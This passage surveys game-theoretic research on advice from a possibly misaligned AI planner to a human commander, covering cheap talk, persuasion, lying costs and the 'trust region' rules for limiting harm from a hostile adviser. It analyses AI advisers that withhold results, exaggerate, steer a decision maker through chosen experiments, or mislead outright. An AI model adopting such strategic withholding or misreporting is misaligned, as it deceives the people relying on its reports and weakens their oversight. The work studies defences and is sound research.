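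When only the planner sees the reading, it hides some results. In the example, it would withhold readings in a band 0.05 wide, just below the reading that would lead her to the same decision as silence. She knows this and treats silence as a sign of a low number, which gives the planner another reason to find evidence it can show. Che and Kartik prove that some difference of opinion is better for the decision maker than none, because for small differences the benefit of the extra effort outweighs the harm from hidden results. A small difference in goals is not guaranteed to help her, and in their numerical example it makes her worse off. She also loses the benefit if she lets the adviser decide, because it then has nobody to persuade.

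Ilinov and colleagues reach a related conclusion with a different argument. Suppose one of two plans is right, and choosing it gives a payoff of 1 while choosing the other gives 0. A planner that is 80% sure which is right will give up at most 0.2 of payoff to find out, while one that considers them equally likely will give up as much as 0.5. A commander who leans towards one plan can therefore gain from a planner less sure than she is, because it has more reason to investigate.

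Both results require an adviser that wants to limit the effort it spends finding evidence. An AI planner's objective may not penalize computation. If the chance of finding evidence is fixed, the best adviser in Che and Kartik's model is one who shares the decision maker's prior.

Differing priors also create room for persuasion. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) study a sender who chooses what a public experiment will reveal and cannot hide the result. They give conditions under which the sender gains for almost every pair of different priors, even where a common prior would allow no gain. The main condition is that the receiver's action depends only on her expectation of some quantity, as the commander's does.

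Suppose the planner always wants the commander to make the largest possible commitment. Cheap talk is useless to the planner, and with a common prior so are experiments, because the commander's average commitment after any experiment equals her prior mean. Suppose also that the right share is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The commander considers the three equally likely, while the planner gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. With no experiment, she commits 0.5. If an experiment revealed the exact share, the planner would expect her to commit 0.47 on average, so it prefers no experiment to that one. But if an experiment revealed only whether the share is 0.8, she would commit either 0.8 or 0.35, and the planner would expect an average of 0.53. The planner gains from this experiment because it thinks a share of 0.8 is more likely than she does.

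The commander also gains by her own prior, under which her expected loss falls from 0.06 to 0.015. She has no reason to refuse the study, but she would learn more from one that the planner would not choose. A planner can therefore steer her by choosing which questions to study, without making any false statements.

The planner must know the receiver's prior to choose this study. *Persuading skeptics and reaffirming believers* (2014), an earlier version of the same work, extends the analysis to a sender who does not know it. Kosterina considers a sender who plans for the least favourable prior the receiver might have, such as a drug company that knows only roughly how safe a regulator thinks its product is.

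### A commander who is unsure of her own prior

The commander may have no settled prior. *Ambiguous Cheap Talk* (Li, 2022) uses the standard game with a known bias but gives the receiver a range of possible priors, and she chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome. If she considers every distribution possible, her best response to a message is the midpoint of its interval, since any other choice is further from one of the two ends.

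She would respond the same way if she considered every share equally likely, so the four-interval equilibrium for a bias of 0.04 is unchanged, provided that the planner knows how she decides. She can no longer calculate an expected loss, but she can guarantee that her error never exceeds 0.245, half the length of the top interval.

A commander who only partly trusts her best guess is harder to predict. She gives extra weight to states far from her chosen action, which can push her above both the midpoint and the average of her best guess. In Li's example, three quarters of the probability is spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.5, and the rest between 0.75 and 1. The midpoint and the average are both 0.5, but a commander who partly trusts this guess chooses more than 0.5 because the upper group is farther away. If the planner is biased upwards, this brings her choice closer to what it wants,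 and more information can pass. In other cases her doubts push her down and less information passes. Li's receiver doubts only the odds of the states, not the sender's strategy.

### How much talk would agreement take?

The commander and the planner could try to talk until their views converge. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication this takes when everyone is honest. N parties try to bring their estimates of M quantities to within ε of one another. Each quantity depends on which of D situations holds. The distance between the parties' priors, ν, is the sum of the differences in probability over all the situations.

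In the worst case, any method needs a number of bits (yes-or-no digits) that grows at least in proportion to MN² log(1/ε). Nayebi proves a higher bound for methods in which the parties first build a common prior and no single bit changes anyone's odds by more than a fixed factor. There the number grows at least in proportion to

MN²·[Dν + log(1/ε)].

The term Dν arises because the priors differ. If the right share depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, D is about a million. With ν = 0.1, Dν is about 100,000, and each further fact doubles it. Once the parties have a common prior, the number of messages sufficient for agreement depends on the accuracy they want but not on the number of situations.

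These bounds describe how demanding agreement can be in the worst case, but it is still possible, and Nayebi gives procedures that reach it. A commander could also make a good decision without agreement, by adopting the planner's estimate after hearing one number. But she would have to trust the planner, and Nayebi notes that strategic misreporting can only make agreement harder.

### When the parties disagree about the bias

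*Divergent Interpretation and Divergent Prediction in Communication* (Miura and Yamashita, 2018) shows that even if the commander and the planner both know that the planner's bias is very small, this may not be enough for the commander to trust it. In the model, the state and the action can be any number, losses are squared, and it is common knowledge that the bias lies between −ε and +ε. The model leaves open what each party believes about the bias within those limits and about the other's beliefs. The paper considers equilibria in which the planner reports the truth and the commander follows the report whenever both take it for granted that the bias is zero.

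Their theorem is that for every ε above zero, some belief structure allows such an equilibrium, and that in every such equilibrium any action can follow any state.

The construction uses the same cycle of exaggeration and discounting that rules out full honesty when the bias is known, but each party may now be wrong about how many steps of the cycle the other has reasoned through. Let ε be 0.01 and the right share 0.40. A trusting commander assumes the planner has no bias and commits whatever share it reports. A planner with a bias of +0.01 that expects a trusting commander reports 0.41. A commander who expects that planner subtracts 0.01 from the report, and so on.

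After k rounds the planner adds 0.01k and the commander subtracts 0.01k. Each adjustment is correct against the expected opponent but leads to errors against a different one. If an honest planner reports 0.40 to a commander who is 20 rounds along, she commits 0.20. If a planner 20 rounds along inflates 0.40 to 0.60 and the commander trusts the report, she commits 0.60. Both errors are 20 percentage points, even though everyone involved believes the bias is at most one percentage point. The chain of beliefs has no last step, so the errors can keep growing.

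Miura and Yamashita attribute the damage to the combination of divergent interpretation and divergent prediction. Interpretation diverges when commanders with different beliefs draw different conclusions from the same message, and prediction diverges when planners with different beliefs expect different reactions to the same message. In their example, a referee who expects employers to discount praise writes "extremely good" instead of "very good" in a letter of recommendation. This makes the letters harder to interpret and leads employers to discount them in different ways.

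Variation among planners alone, or among commanders alone, does little harm. If all planners expect the same reaction to each message, a planner's choice depends only on the state plus its bias, not on its beliefs about the commander's beliefs. The same holds if all commanders interpret messages alike, since there is then only one reaction to predict. Miura and Yamashita prove that in either case the possible actions in any state are bounded. Under mild conditions on the distribution of states, the average spread of these actions, excluding very unlikely extremes, also approaches zero as ε shrinks.

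This problem therefore does not affect the results for an unknown bias with an agreed distribution. When the state and the bias follow a common prior and nobody has private beliefs beyond it, every commander interprets a message in the same way, and every planner knows what that interpretation is.

### Are these beliefs contrived?

Miura and Yamashita themselves raise the objection that their theorem depends on an infinite hierarchy of systematically mistaken beliefs, constructed for the purpose. Without a common prior, the theorem also cannot show how likely the bad outcomes are.

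They reply with a second model in which one common prior covers everything, including who believes what. A biased planner nearly always faces a commander who knows its exact bias, but with a small probability q it faces one who takes reports literally. With squared losses, the planner wants the commander's commitment to exceed the right share by its bias d on average. The commander who knows the bias corrects for it and commits the right share, so the literal-minded one must overcommit by d/q.

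With ε = 0.1, q is about 1 in 900, so the error can reach 90. The commander's expected loss is (1 − ε)²/(3ε), which is 2.7 at ε = 0.1 and about 33 at ε = 0.01. As the bound on the bias tightens, misunderstandings become rarer but grow so much larger that the expected loss rises without limit. Uncertainty about what the other side believes about the bias can therefore be enough to cause large losses, even when the two sides share a prior.

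This reply has limits, most of which Miura and Yamashita acknowledge. The second model treats every number on an infinite line as an equally likely state, which no probability distribution can do. The belief structure also changes with ε. They show that one bad equilibrium exists but don't show that every equilibrium of this kind is bad. An error of 90 is impossible for a share between 0 and 1, though they report a slightly weaker version of the main theorem for a limited range.

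The theorem is best read as a warning that a small bias does not guarantee small errors, rather than as a forecast of large ones. With a limit of 0.01, the commander loses two or three percentage points after two or three rounds of second-guessing, and large errors require long chains of mismatched expectations. But an AI planner and its user have few ways to find out where the other is in such a chain.

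The damage occurs only when both kinds of divergence are present, so the commander can prevent it by removing one. She can do this by making a binding promise to follow every recommendation, which would also help her against a known bias. Every planner then expects the same reaction and reports the right share plus its own bias. Her error is therefore at most ε, provided that she keeps the promise and is right that the bias is no larger than ε.

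## What if the adviser's goal is not a shifted version of the receiver's?

A bias of 0.04 raises the planner's favourite share by four points, but that favourite still rises and falls with the right share, as the commander's does. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) states the Crawford–Sobel model's assumption that both parties want a higher action when the state is higher, and partitions depend on this assumption. Given a choice between commitments of 0.3 and 0.7, a planner with a bias of 0.04 prefers 0.7 exactly when the right share is above 0.46, so the commander can learn something about the battlefield from its choice.

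An AI system's goal may not have this form. Suppose training gave the planner the goal of keeping as many vehicles as possible moving. It then prefers 0.7 to 0.3 whatever the enemy is doing, so the commander learns nothing about the right share from its choice.

### Alien and hostile objectives

The vehicle-moving planner has an alien objective, meaning one unrelated to the receiver's. A hostile objective is the opposite of the receiver's, so the planner gains whatever the commander loses. Unlike a hostile planner, an alien one may have no use for its knowledge of the right share. If the commander obeyed every recommendation, the vehicle-moving planner would always recommend the whole reserve, and her expected loss would be 0.333. A hostile planner would recommend whichever end of the range was further from the right share, and her expected loss would be 0.583.

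A commander who reasons correctly can't gain from a planner's advice if their payoffs are exactly opposed. She can secure her no-advice payoff by ignoring the planner, and the planner can keep her from getting more by sending messages that reveal nothing. Kamada and Siththaranjan (2025), in *When Can Communication Be Informative?*, find that when the receiver has only two actions, the alignment of preferences determines whether messages can carry information. With more actions, they find that an informative equilibrium may exist even when preferences are perfectly misaligned. But if the receiver's loss is exactly the adviser's gain, the information in such an equilibrium does not raise the receiver's average payoff.

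An alien planner has no stake in misleading her as such, which leaves more room for communication.

### Credible comparisons

If an adviser cares only about the action and always wants more of it, no message about a single quantity is credible. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) shows that the same adviser can be believed when it compares two quantities.

Suppose the commander has two targets, north and south, with a separate reserve for each. The right share of each reserve to commit is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, independently of the other. The planner tries to maximize the sum of the two commitments, and it reports only which target deserves the larger share. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3 and the smaller 1/3, so the commander commits 2/3 in the north and 1/3 in the south after hearing "north", and does the reverse after hearing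 "south". The sum is 1 either way, so the planner gains nothing by lying. The report lowers the commander's expected loss, added over both targets, from 0.167 to 0.111.

A planner that favours one target can be credible too, provided the commander knows how strong that preference is. Suppose it values commitments in the north four times as much as those in the south. If asked simply to rank the two targets, it would always answer "north". The two parties can instead use a different dividing line, with the planner saying "south" whenever the right share there exceeds 0.32 plus 0.36 times the right share in the north. The commander then commits 0.56 to the north and 0.26 to the south after hearing "north", and 0.44 and 0.74 after hearing "south". With the north weighted four times as heavily, both pairs are worth 2.5 to the planner. It gains nothing by exaggerating, because saying "north" raises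 the commitment there by only 0.12 and lowers the one in the south by 0.48.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that there is always a line that leaves the planner indifferent between the two messages. Suppose a line runs through the middle of the square of possible states, and the planner says on which side the truth lies. Turning the line through half a circle swaps the two messages, so if the planner preferred one message at the start, it prefers the other at the end. Its preference changes continuously as the line turns, so it must be indifferent at some angle. The argument works for any continuous utility over actions and any prior that gives every region some probability, and a more general theorem extends it to more than two dimensions.

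If the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the commitments, it can make finer comparisons. With equal weights, the commander can learn the exact difference between the two right shares, which reduces her loss to 0.083, but she never learns whether the two targets together deserve a lot or a little. With ten targets, the planner can reveal almost everything on nine of the ten dimensions. Battaglini's result for two planners also relies on dimensions without conflict, but here one planner is enough.

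### What a known alien adviser gains

The planner that adds up commitments gains nothing by talking, since the sum is the same with or without advice. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that, in general, talk helps an adviser who prefers extreme outcomes to balanced ones and hurts one who prefers balanced outcomes. In one of their examples, a seller with two products wants to make a sale and doesn't care which product sells. Naming the better product raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A planner whose score depended on the smaller of the two commitments would prefer to give no information, because the ranking lowers that commitment from 1/2 to 1/3.

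Lipnowski and Ravid's *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2020) extends the analysis to any adviser whose motives are known and do not depend on the true state of the world. They find that such an adviser gains credibility by making its self-serving messages less informative. In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. The same structure fits a commander who can choose plan A, choose plan B or hold back. Exactly one plan is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. In the version from *Robust equilibria in binary cheap-talk games* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023), the right plan is worth 4 to the commander, the wrong one 0 and holding back 3, so she chooses a plan only if she is at least 75% sure it is right. Whichever plan is good, the planner advising her gets 2 if she chooses plan B, 1 if she chooses plan A and 0 if she holds back.

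If she believed every recommendation, the planner would always recommend B. In the planner's best equilibrium, it recommends B whenever B is right, and also a third of the time when A is right. A recommendation of B then makes her 75% sure that B is right, which leaves her indifferent between going ahead and holding back, and she goes ahead half the time. Each recommendation is then worth 1 to the planner, so it gains nothing by changing how often it recommends each plan. The planner's expected payoff rises from 0 without advice to 1, and hers rises from 3 to 3.33. All her gain comes from recommendations of A, because when the planner recommends B, she does no better on average than by holding back.

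Both would do better if the planner could commit to telling the truth, which would give her 4 and the planner 1.5. Such inefficiency is normal. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) shows that cheap talk with a state-independent adviser is efficient only if the receiver is certain to take the adviser's favourite action.

An alien planner can be informative even about a single number, if its favourite actions lie at both ends of the range. Lipnowski and Ravid describe a broker who earns a fee on every trade, so wants the client to buy or sell as much as possible. Similarly, suppose the commander's standing plan is to commit half the reserve, and the planner's objective rewards any change to that plan, up or down. The planner can then truthfully say whether the right share is above or below one half. The commander responds by committing 0.75 or 0.25, which the planner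 likes equally. Her loss is 0.0208, compared with 0.0352 when the planner shares her goal except for a known bias of 0.12. So an adviser with an unrelated goal can be more useful than one with a similar goal, if the commander knows exactly what the unrelated goal is.

### Why slight doubt about the goal is fatal

These equilibria all require the planner to be exactly indifferent between its messages. Suppose it values a commitment in the south x times as much as one in the north. In the ranking game, "north" gives it 2/3 + x/3 and "south" gives it 1/3 + 2x/3, a difference of (1 − x)/3, which is zero only if x is exactly 1. At x = 0.999, the planner says "north" in every state. A commander who still takes the message as a true ranking loses 0.222, compared with 0.167 if she had ignored it.

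The commander can't solve the problem by choosing a different dividing line. In *The (non-)robustness of influential cheap talk equilibria*, Diehl and Kuzmics (2014) let x lie anywhere in a continuous range, however narrow, with no single value having positive probability. For any two pairs of commitments, at most one value of x makes the planner indifferent, so the probability of an indifferent planner is zero. Every other planner has a favourite message and sends it whatever the state. The commander therefore learns something about x but nothing about the targets, which leaves only babbling. The same proof covers other utilities, provided that no two possible planners are indifferent between the same two actions.

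A bias does not cause this collapse. If the planner's goal is the commander's goal shifted by a little, the planner strictly prefers the honest message in almost every state and is indifferent only at the boundaries between messages. Doubt about the bias only makes the commander unsure where those boundaries lie. Diehl and Kuzmics give an example that, in the commander's terms, has two messages and a bias anywhere between −0.04 and +0.04. This uncertainty changes her response to the upper message from 0.75 to 0.7495.

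*Robust Communication* extends the collapse to advisers whose preferences are statistically independent of the receiver's, in almost any setting with finitely many actions. An earlier version, Barton (2024), *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, explains why. For any informative strategy, there is another that sends the same messages equally often but at random. An adviser who doesn't care about the state gets the same payoff from both, however the receiver responds, so it never has a strict reason to be informative. In most games, small private differences in taste do no harm because the other players can adjust their behaviour to offset them. The receiver can't do that here, because no response makes informative advice strictly better for the adviser.

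Chakraborty and Harbaugh anticipated some of this, showing that communication is still possible if one exact utility function is likely enough, or if there are fewer possible utility functions than dimensions of the problem. Suppose there is a 90% chance that x is exactly 1, and otherwise it is equally likely to be slightly above or slightly below 1. The ranking still works, and the commander's loss is 0.122. But it's hard to see what could justify 90% confidence in an exact number when the planner's objective came from a training process that nobody fully understands.

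A better defence is that the temptation is small. At x = 0.999, a false ranking gains the planner only 0.0003, and an adviser that ignored gains this small would still be honest. A busy human analyst might plausibly ignore them, but an AI system that optimises its objective closely is less likely to.

Communication can fail even when the receiver knows the adviser's goal perfectly. In an appendix, Diehl and Kuzmics suppose that the adviser's utility is common knowledge but that the adviser has private beliefs about the receiver's prior. Advisers with different beliefs expect different reactions to the same message, so again almost none is indifferent between messages, and communication fails in the same way. When only the receiver's prior is private and everyone knows what the adviser believes about it, an informative equilibrium still exists.

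### Small concerns that restore communication

An alien planner is nearly indifferent between its messages, so a very weak additional motive can decide which one it sends. *Robust Communication* proves that adding even the slightest hostility to a known alien objective ends useful communication, leaving the receiver to take only actions that she could equally well have taken without advice. A slight preference for telling the truth can instead support useful communication.

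Kartik models an adviser's reluctance to lie as a lying cost. Each message has a literal meaning, such as "the right share is 0.44", and the cost grows with the distance between that meaning and the truth. Suppose the cost is the squared gap between claim and truth, and the planner has the usual bias of 0.04. Over most of the range, the planner exaggerates by 0.04, so it reports 0.44 when it sees 0.40, and the commander subtracts 0.04 and commits exactly the right share. Without lying costs, the exaggeration and discounting had no end, but now they stop at 0.04, where the cost of exaggerating slightly more equals the benefit. Only states above about 0.94 share a message, because the planner runs out of higher numbers to claim. The commander's loss falls from 0.0132 to about 0.00001.

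The penalty for lying has to be large relative to the conflict of interest. With the same penalty and a bias of 1, the planner reveals the right share only when that share is below about 0.09, and the commander's loss is 0.063.

Even a tiny penalty for lying can help with an alien planner. Diehl and Kuzmics subtract from the planner's utility a small number ε times the distance between its message and the truth. Suppose the two messages in the ranking game are "north 2/3, south 1/3" and "north 1/3, south 2/3". If the truth is 0.2 in the north and 0.9 in the south, the second message is much closer to it. With ε = 0.01, sending the first message instead lowers the planner's utility by an extra 0.0047, about fourteen times what it would gain from lying at x = 0.999. The planner therefore tells the truth except when the two right shares are nearly equal. With this penalty, all the equilibria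 that Chakraborty and Harbaugh construct still hold, even under a little uncertainty about x.

The result is less reassuring if the planner cares about what the commander ends up believing. Diehl and Kuzmics replace the penalty for literal lying with a small penalty for the distance between the commander's action and the truth, which amounts to giving the planner a little sympathy for her. All the straight-line equilibria survive when the planner weights the two targets equally, but only two survive when it cares twice as much about the north. None survive in a third example, where the planner's main goal concerns only the north and a high correct share in the south makes a high one in the north less likely. Saying "the south deserves a lot" would lower the commander's estimate for the north, so the planner never wants to say it, and its sympathy is too weak to change this.

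Sympathy can prevent persuasion that would benefit both sides. In an example from *Robust Communication*, an insurance seller advises a customer who needs full cover, partial cover or none. For some priors, a seller who cares only about sales can persuade the customer to buy, and the customer is better off on average. But this sends some people who need no cover towards the most expensive policy, which a slightly sympathetic seller won't do. In the only remaining equilibrium, the customer learns nothing and buys nothing. For choices along a scale, such as how much of an asset to hold, sympathy instead preserves the equilibrium that a broker likes best, in which the broker recommends buying when the ideal holding is high and selling when it is low.

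Steg and colleagues ask which equilibria survive small changes to the planner's preferences when there are only two states, as in the choice between plans A and B. If the planner doesn't care about the state, there are equilibria that give it any score from 0 to 1, but only those with scores of 0 and 1 survive. In the other equilibria, both messages leave the commander unsure, so the planner sends both in each state and must be indifferent between them in each state. Once its preferences vary slightly with the state, indifference in one state no longer implies indifference in the other, and the commander can't produce both by adjusting how often she attacks. In the equilibrium with a score of 1, a recommendation of A proves that A is right, so the planner has to be indifferent only when A is right.

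With two states, the adviser's best equilibrium payoff can always be achieved in an equilibrium that survives some range of small changes to the adviser's preferences, but only babbling survives every possible small change.

### What would trained honesty have to be like?

Developers can try to train an AI system to be honest, and a disposition to honesty might act as a lying cost, but only if the cost depends on the truth. Training a planner to hedge, add caveats or avoid strong recommendations changes its payoff from each message by the same amount in every state. An alien planner with these habits therefore still sends its one preferred message regardless of the facts.

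What the system counts as a lie also matters. In Kartik's model, the cost attaches to the literal meaning of a statement rather than the belief it produces. Literal honesty is a modest standard, and his planner still exaggerates in equilibrium. But Diehl and Kuzmics's comparison suggests that, for an alien planner, it can be more dependable than a concern for the listener's beliefs, which may leave no informative equilibrium. However, a literal standard needs claims precise enough to be false. "The north looks promising" is compatible with almost any right share, so even a planner with a strong aversion to false statements could say it in every state.

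Larger lies should carry larger penalties. *Robust Communication* considers an adviser who faces the same penalty for every lie. With many states, the only equilibria that usually survive are those in which only one message is ever a lie or the adviser lies in only one state. This is because a flat penalty makes it hard to deter the adviser from one lie without tempting it to tell the same lie in another state. Many more equilibria survive if the adviser presents evidence that rules out particular states, and fabricating evidence is penalized slightly more than presenting genuine evidence. This suggests training an AI planner to give specific reasons and not to invent them, as well as to avoid false conclusions.

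The disposition must also be strong enough for the amount of doubt about the goal. In the ranking game, ε = 0.01 was ample when x was 0.999. If x is 0.5, the planner gains 0.167 from a false "north", and with the same two messages ε would have to be above 0.35 to deter it even in the clearest cases. The commander doesn't need to know the exact strength of the disposition, since the equilibria that survive in Barton's analysis also hold under private variation in it, as long as the variation stays within the right range. She does need reason to believe that it is strong enough for the goals the planner might have, and a test that finds few false statements when the planner has little to gain from them doesn't provide one.

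Outside pressure can sometimes replace an inner reluctance to lie. Kartik mentions audits that penalise false reports, and shows that gullible listeners can have the same effect as a lying cost. If a listener might take the report literally, a planner with a bias of 0.04 has reason not to exaggerate too far, because that listener would commit a larger share than even the planner wants. But this depends on the planner's preferred share moving with the right one. If the planner only wants as many vehicles moving as possible, a gullible listener gives it no reason for restraint.

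## What can a receiver guarantee when following advice from an adviser that may be hostile?

An alien planner's advice was useful only if the commander knew its goal almost exactly, or if some extra motive, such as a reluctance to lie, kept it truthful. She can avoid guessing its goal by preparing for the most harmful advice that any misaligned planner could give. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) works out the best way to use advice on that basis, with AI advisers as its main application.

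Their adviser is aligned with a known probability α, in which case it truthfully reports what it believes. Otherwise it can send any message at all. The receiver chooses a rule σ, which assigns an action to every report, and judges it by

V(σ) = α · E[payoff if reports are truthful] + (1 − α) · min over β of E[payoff if reports follow β].

E is the expected value, and β is a misaligned adviser's way of choosing its reports. The minimum is taken at the β that hurts the receiver most, so the model treats every misaligned adviser as hostile. Dworczak and Smolin explain that they do this because the receiver can't rule out any output, and they don't assume that misaligned systems are malicious. A max-min rule is one chosen to give the best result in the worst case. If α is right, the receiver's expected payoff is at least V(σ), whatever a misaligned adviser's goal is.

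### Which reports should the commander believe?

Let α be 0.9 and the right share be uniform between 0 and 1, as before. If the commander obeyed every report, her expected loss would be zero with an aligned planner and 0.583 with a hostile one that sends her to the wrong end of the range, as in the earlier example. Her overall expected loss would be 0.0583, which is lower than the 0.0833 without advice, but she can reduce it further.

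Suppose she follows reports between c and 1 − c exactly, treats anything lower as c, and treats anything higher as 1 − c. A narrower range costs her more when an aligned planner reports an extreme share, but it limits what a hostile one can do. At the best c, the right share averages exactly 1 − c over all the occasions on which she commits 1 − c. Those occasions arise when an aligned planner saw more than 1 − c or a hostile one saw less than one half, and they balance when

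α · c²/2 = (1 − α) · (3/8 − c/2).

The left side is her average undercommitment on those occasions, and the right side is her average overcommitment, each weighted by its probability. With α = 0.9, c is 0.24. She commits exactly 0.60 when the report is 0.60, but only 0.76 when the report is 0.95.

| Probability of alignment, α | Reports followed exactly | Most she can expect to lose | The same, if she obeys every report |
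|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0.0833 | 0.2917 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.0808 | 0.2333 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.0666 | 0.1458 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.0364 | 0.0583 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 0.0050 | 0.0058 |

Fully obeying the planner is worse than ignoring it unless α is above 6/7, or about 86%. Following the limited rule is never worse than ignoring the planner.

Dworczak and Smolin call the set of reports that the receiver takes at face value a trust region. In their general model, a report is a belief, meaning a probability for each state, and the receiver replaces an untrusted belief with the closest trusted one. The distance between the two, known as a Bregman distance, is the payoff she would lose by acting on the substitute if the original report were true. With squared losses, this is the squared gap between the two numbers, so the commander replaces an untrusted report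 with the nearer end of her range. Dworczak and Smolin prove that, with finitely many states, every optimal rule is equivalent to a trust-region rule of this kind.

A receiver who has her own evidence combines it with the adjusted report by Bayes' rule. In Dworczak and Smolin's medical example, an AI system reads an x-ray and reports the probability that a patient is sick, and a doctor who has interviewed the patient decides whether to order more tests. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the trust region at α = 0.9 is again 0.24 to 0.76. Suppose the AI reports 99%, while the interview alone would suggest 20%. If the doctor took the report literally, she would conclude that the patient has a 96% chance of being sick. Cutting the report to 76% lowers that to 44%, and she doesn't order the tests. If missing a sick patient is the worse error, the region shifts upwards, so she believes more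 of the high reports and fewer of the low ones. She should also avoid showing the AI her interview notes, because a misaligned system could use them to choose a more damaging report.

### Why the commander needs no commitment

When the planner's bias is known, the commander could do better by promising to follow every recommendation, but she would then want to break the promise. She needs no such promise to use a trust region, because her contest with a hostile planner is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Dworczak and Smolin use a minimax theorem, which implies here that the best payoff she can guarantee by choosing her rule first equals the payoff she would get if she knew the planner's most harmful strategy and replied to it. The two sides therefore have strategies that are best replies to each other, so she has no reason to depart from her own.

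If the planner reports 0.95, the commander commits only 0.76 in equilibrium. An aligned planner would mean the report literally, but a hostile planner that sees a low share spreads its false reports between 0.76 and 1. It sends the higher ones more often, so that the right share averages 0.76 after each of these reports, which makes 0.76 the commander's best commitment after any of them. The hostile planner has no reason to prefer one of these reports to another, since they all lead to the same commitment.

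Dworczak and Smolin prove that such a pair exists when the adviser has finitely many possible beliefs and the receiver has finitely many possible private signals, and they construct it directly for a problem with two states. Their result also means that one can show a proposed rule is optimal by finding a most-harmful strategy for the adviser against which the rule is the receiver's best reply to every report.

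In this equilibrium, reports are exact in the middle of the range and uninformative beyond the limits, whereas in a Crawford–Sobel partition they are vague throughout. A planner with a bias of 0.04 gains from small exaggerations, which make reports imprecise across the whole range. A hostile planner instead moves the commander as far from the truth as she will go, which is always to one end of her range. Only an aligned planner therefore sends moderate reports, so the commander can take them literally.

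A planner with a known bias can still be as useful as one that is probably honest but may be hostile. With a known bias of 0.04, the commander's loss in the finest equilibrium was 0.0132. She can guarantee about the same loss with a planner that has a 97% chance of being perfectly honest and a 3% chance of being hostile.

### How likely does alignment have to be?

The commander ignores the planner once α falls to one half, because a hostile planner can then cancel out the honest one's information. If α is one half, the hostile planner can report 0.8 whenever it sees 0.2, and 0.2 whenever it sees 0.8. Either report leaves her with an average of 0.5, which is what she would have committed anyway. If α is lower, the hostile planner can get the same effect by mixing in some random reports.

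Dworczak and Smolin describe this as jamming the signal and call the highest α at which jamming still works the minimal viable alignment. They prove this threshold is never above one half. An adviser that is more likely than not to be aligned is therefore always worth consulting, if any extra information about the state would help the receiver. With two states the threshold is exactly one half, but with N states it can be as low as 1/N.

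A guessing game shows why more states can help. The enemy will come by one of N equally likely roads, and the commander can guard only one. She gets 1 if she picks the right road and 0 otherwise. Without advice, she is right with probability 1/N. If she follows the planner, she is right with probability α, the probability that the planner is aligned, even if a misaligned planner always names a wrong road. Following is therefore better when α is above 1/N. With ten roads, following a planner that has an 80% chance of being hostile still doubles her chance of success, from 10% to 20%. Bad advice does little harm here because she would usually have guessed wrong without it.

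But a large number of states doesn't guarantee a low threshold. The right share of the reserve can take infinitely many values, yet the commander's threshold is one half. Her best commitment depends only on the average right share given the report, so a hostile planner only has to keep that average from varying with the report. Dworczak and Smolin give a symmetric example with any number of states and the same threshold.

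### Why two options lead to all or nothing

The commander could answer an extreme report with a moderate commitment because she had moderate options. Dworczak and Smolin find that if she has only two actions and no information of her own, the best rule is almost always to follow every report or to ignore them all.

Suppose a commander must attack or hold, on the advice of a planner that knows whether the enemy is weak or strong. Holding is worth 0, attacking a weak enemy is worth 1, attacking a strong one is worth −3, and the enemy is equally likely to be either. An aligned planner would send her in only against a weak enemy, for an average gain of 0.5. A hostile one would send her in only against a strong enemy, for an average loss of 1.5. She should therefore follow the advice if the probability that the planner is aligned is above 1.5/(0.5 + 1.5), or 75%, and otherwise hold whatever it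 says.

A partial rule doesn't help, because a hostile planner needs only one report that leads to an attack and one that leads to holding. Once both reports exist, the commander may as well let an aligned planner use all its information. The threshold for α rises as the stakes become more lopsided. If a failed attack meant a loss of 99 instead of 3, α would have to be above 99%.

Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about an institution that lets an AI choose which patients to treat. The institution fixes how many patients are treated but does not know whether the AI is aligned. If it places no limit on how informative the AI's data may be, every gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case. An institution that gives the worst case more than half the weight should therefore not let the AI choose.

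### Is the adviser alien or hostile?

Treating an alien planner as hostile can make the commander far too cautious, depending on her options. Suppose the enemy will come by one of four equally likely roads. She has a matching deployment for each, with a payoff of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. She could also destroy her own supply depots, for a payoff of −L wherever the enemy comes from. The planner is aligned with probability 0.9, and she carries out whatever it recommends. If she ignored it and guessed, her expected payoff would be 0.25.

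If a misaligned planner picks one of the five options at random, it names the right road a fifth of the time and the depots a fifth of the time. Following it is worth

0.9 + 0.1 · (1/5 − L/5) = 0.92 − 0.02L,

which is more than 0.25 as long as L is below 33.5. If a misaligned planner is hostile, it always recommends destroying the depots. Following is then worth 0.9 − 0.1L, which beats guessing only if L is below 6.5. For any cost between these two figures, whether she should listen depends on which kind of misalignment she faces.

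However, random choice is an optimistic model of a misaligned objective. A planner whose goal favours having fewer supplies to manage would always recommend destroying the depots, as a hostile planner would, even though its goal doesn't involve the commander's defeat, while a planner whose goal favours one of the four deployments would never recommend destroying them. The commander therefore needs to know how often misaligned goals favour her worst option. If only 1% of misaligned recommendations are for that option, and the rest are random picks from the four deployments, following the advice is better until L reaches about 675.

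She can also make the question irrelevant by ruling out the fifth option, destroying the depots. An aligned planner would never recommend it, so she can tell from that recommendation that the planner is misaligned. Dworczak and Smolin make the same point about any message that an aligned adviser would never send. If she responds to that recommendation by guessing a road, the worst a hostile planner can do is name a wrong road. Following the planner's other recommendations then guarantees her 0.9, however large L is, and she gets 0.925 if a misaligned planner picks at random. A trust region removes the fifth option automatically, since no belief about the enemy makes it the best choice.

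A drastic option that is occasionally right is harder to handle. Suppose destroying the depots is right 2% of the time, and that it gains 1 when right and loses 20 when wrong. Ruling it out gives up at most 0.018 of expected payoff, while leaving it available lets a hostile planner reduce her expected payoff by almost 2. But if it gained 200 when right, ruling it out would give up 3.6, which is more than the planner could make her lose, so she should keep it. Banning all extreme recommendations is therefore not always the cautious choice.

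### Is the worst case the right case to plan for?

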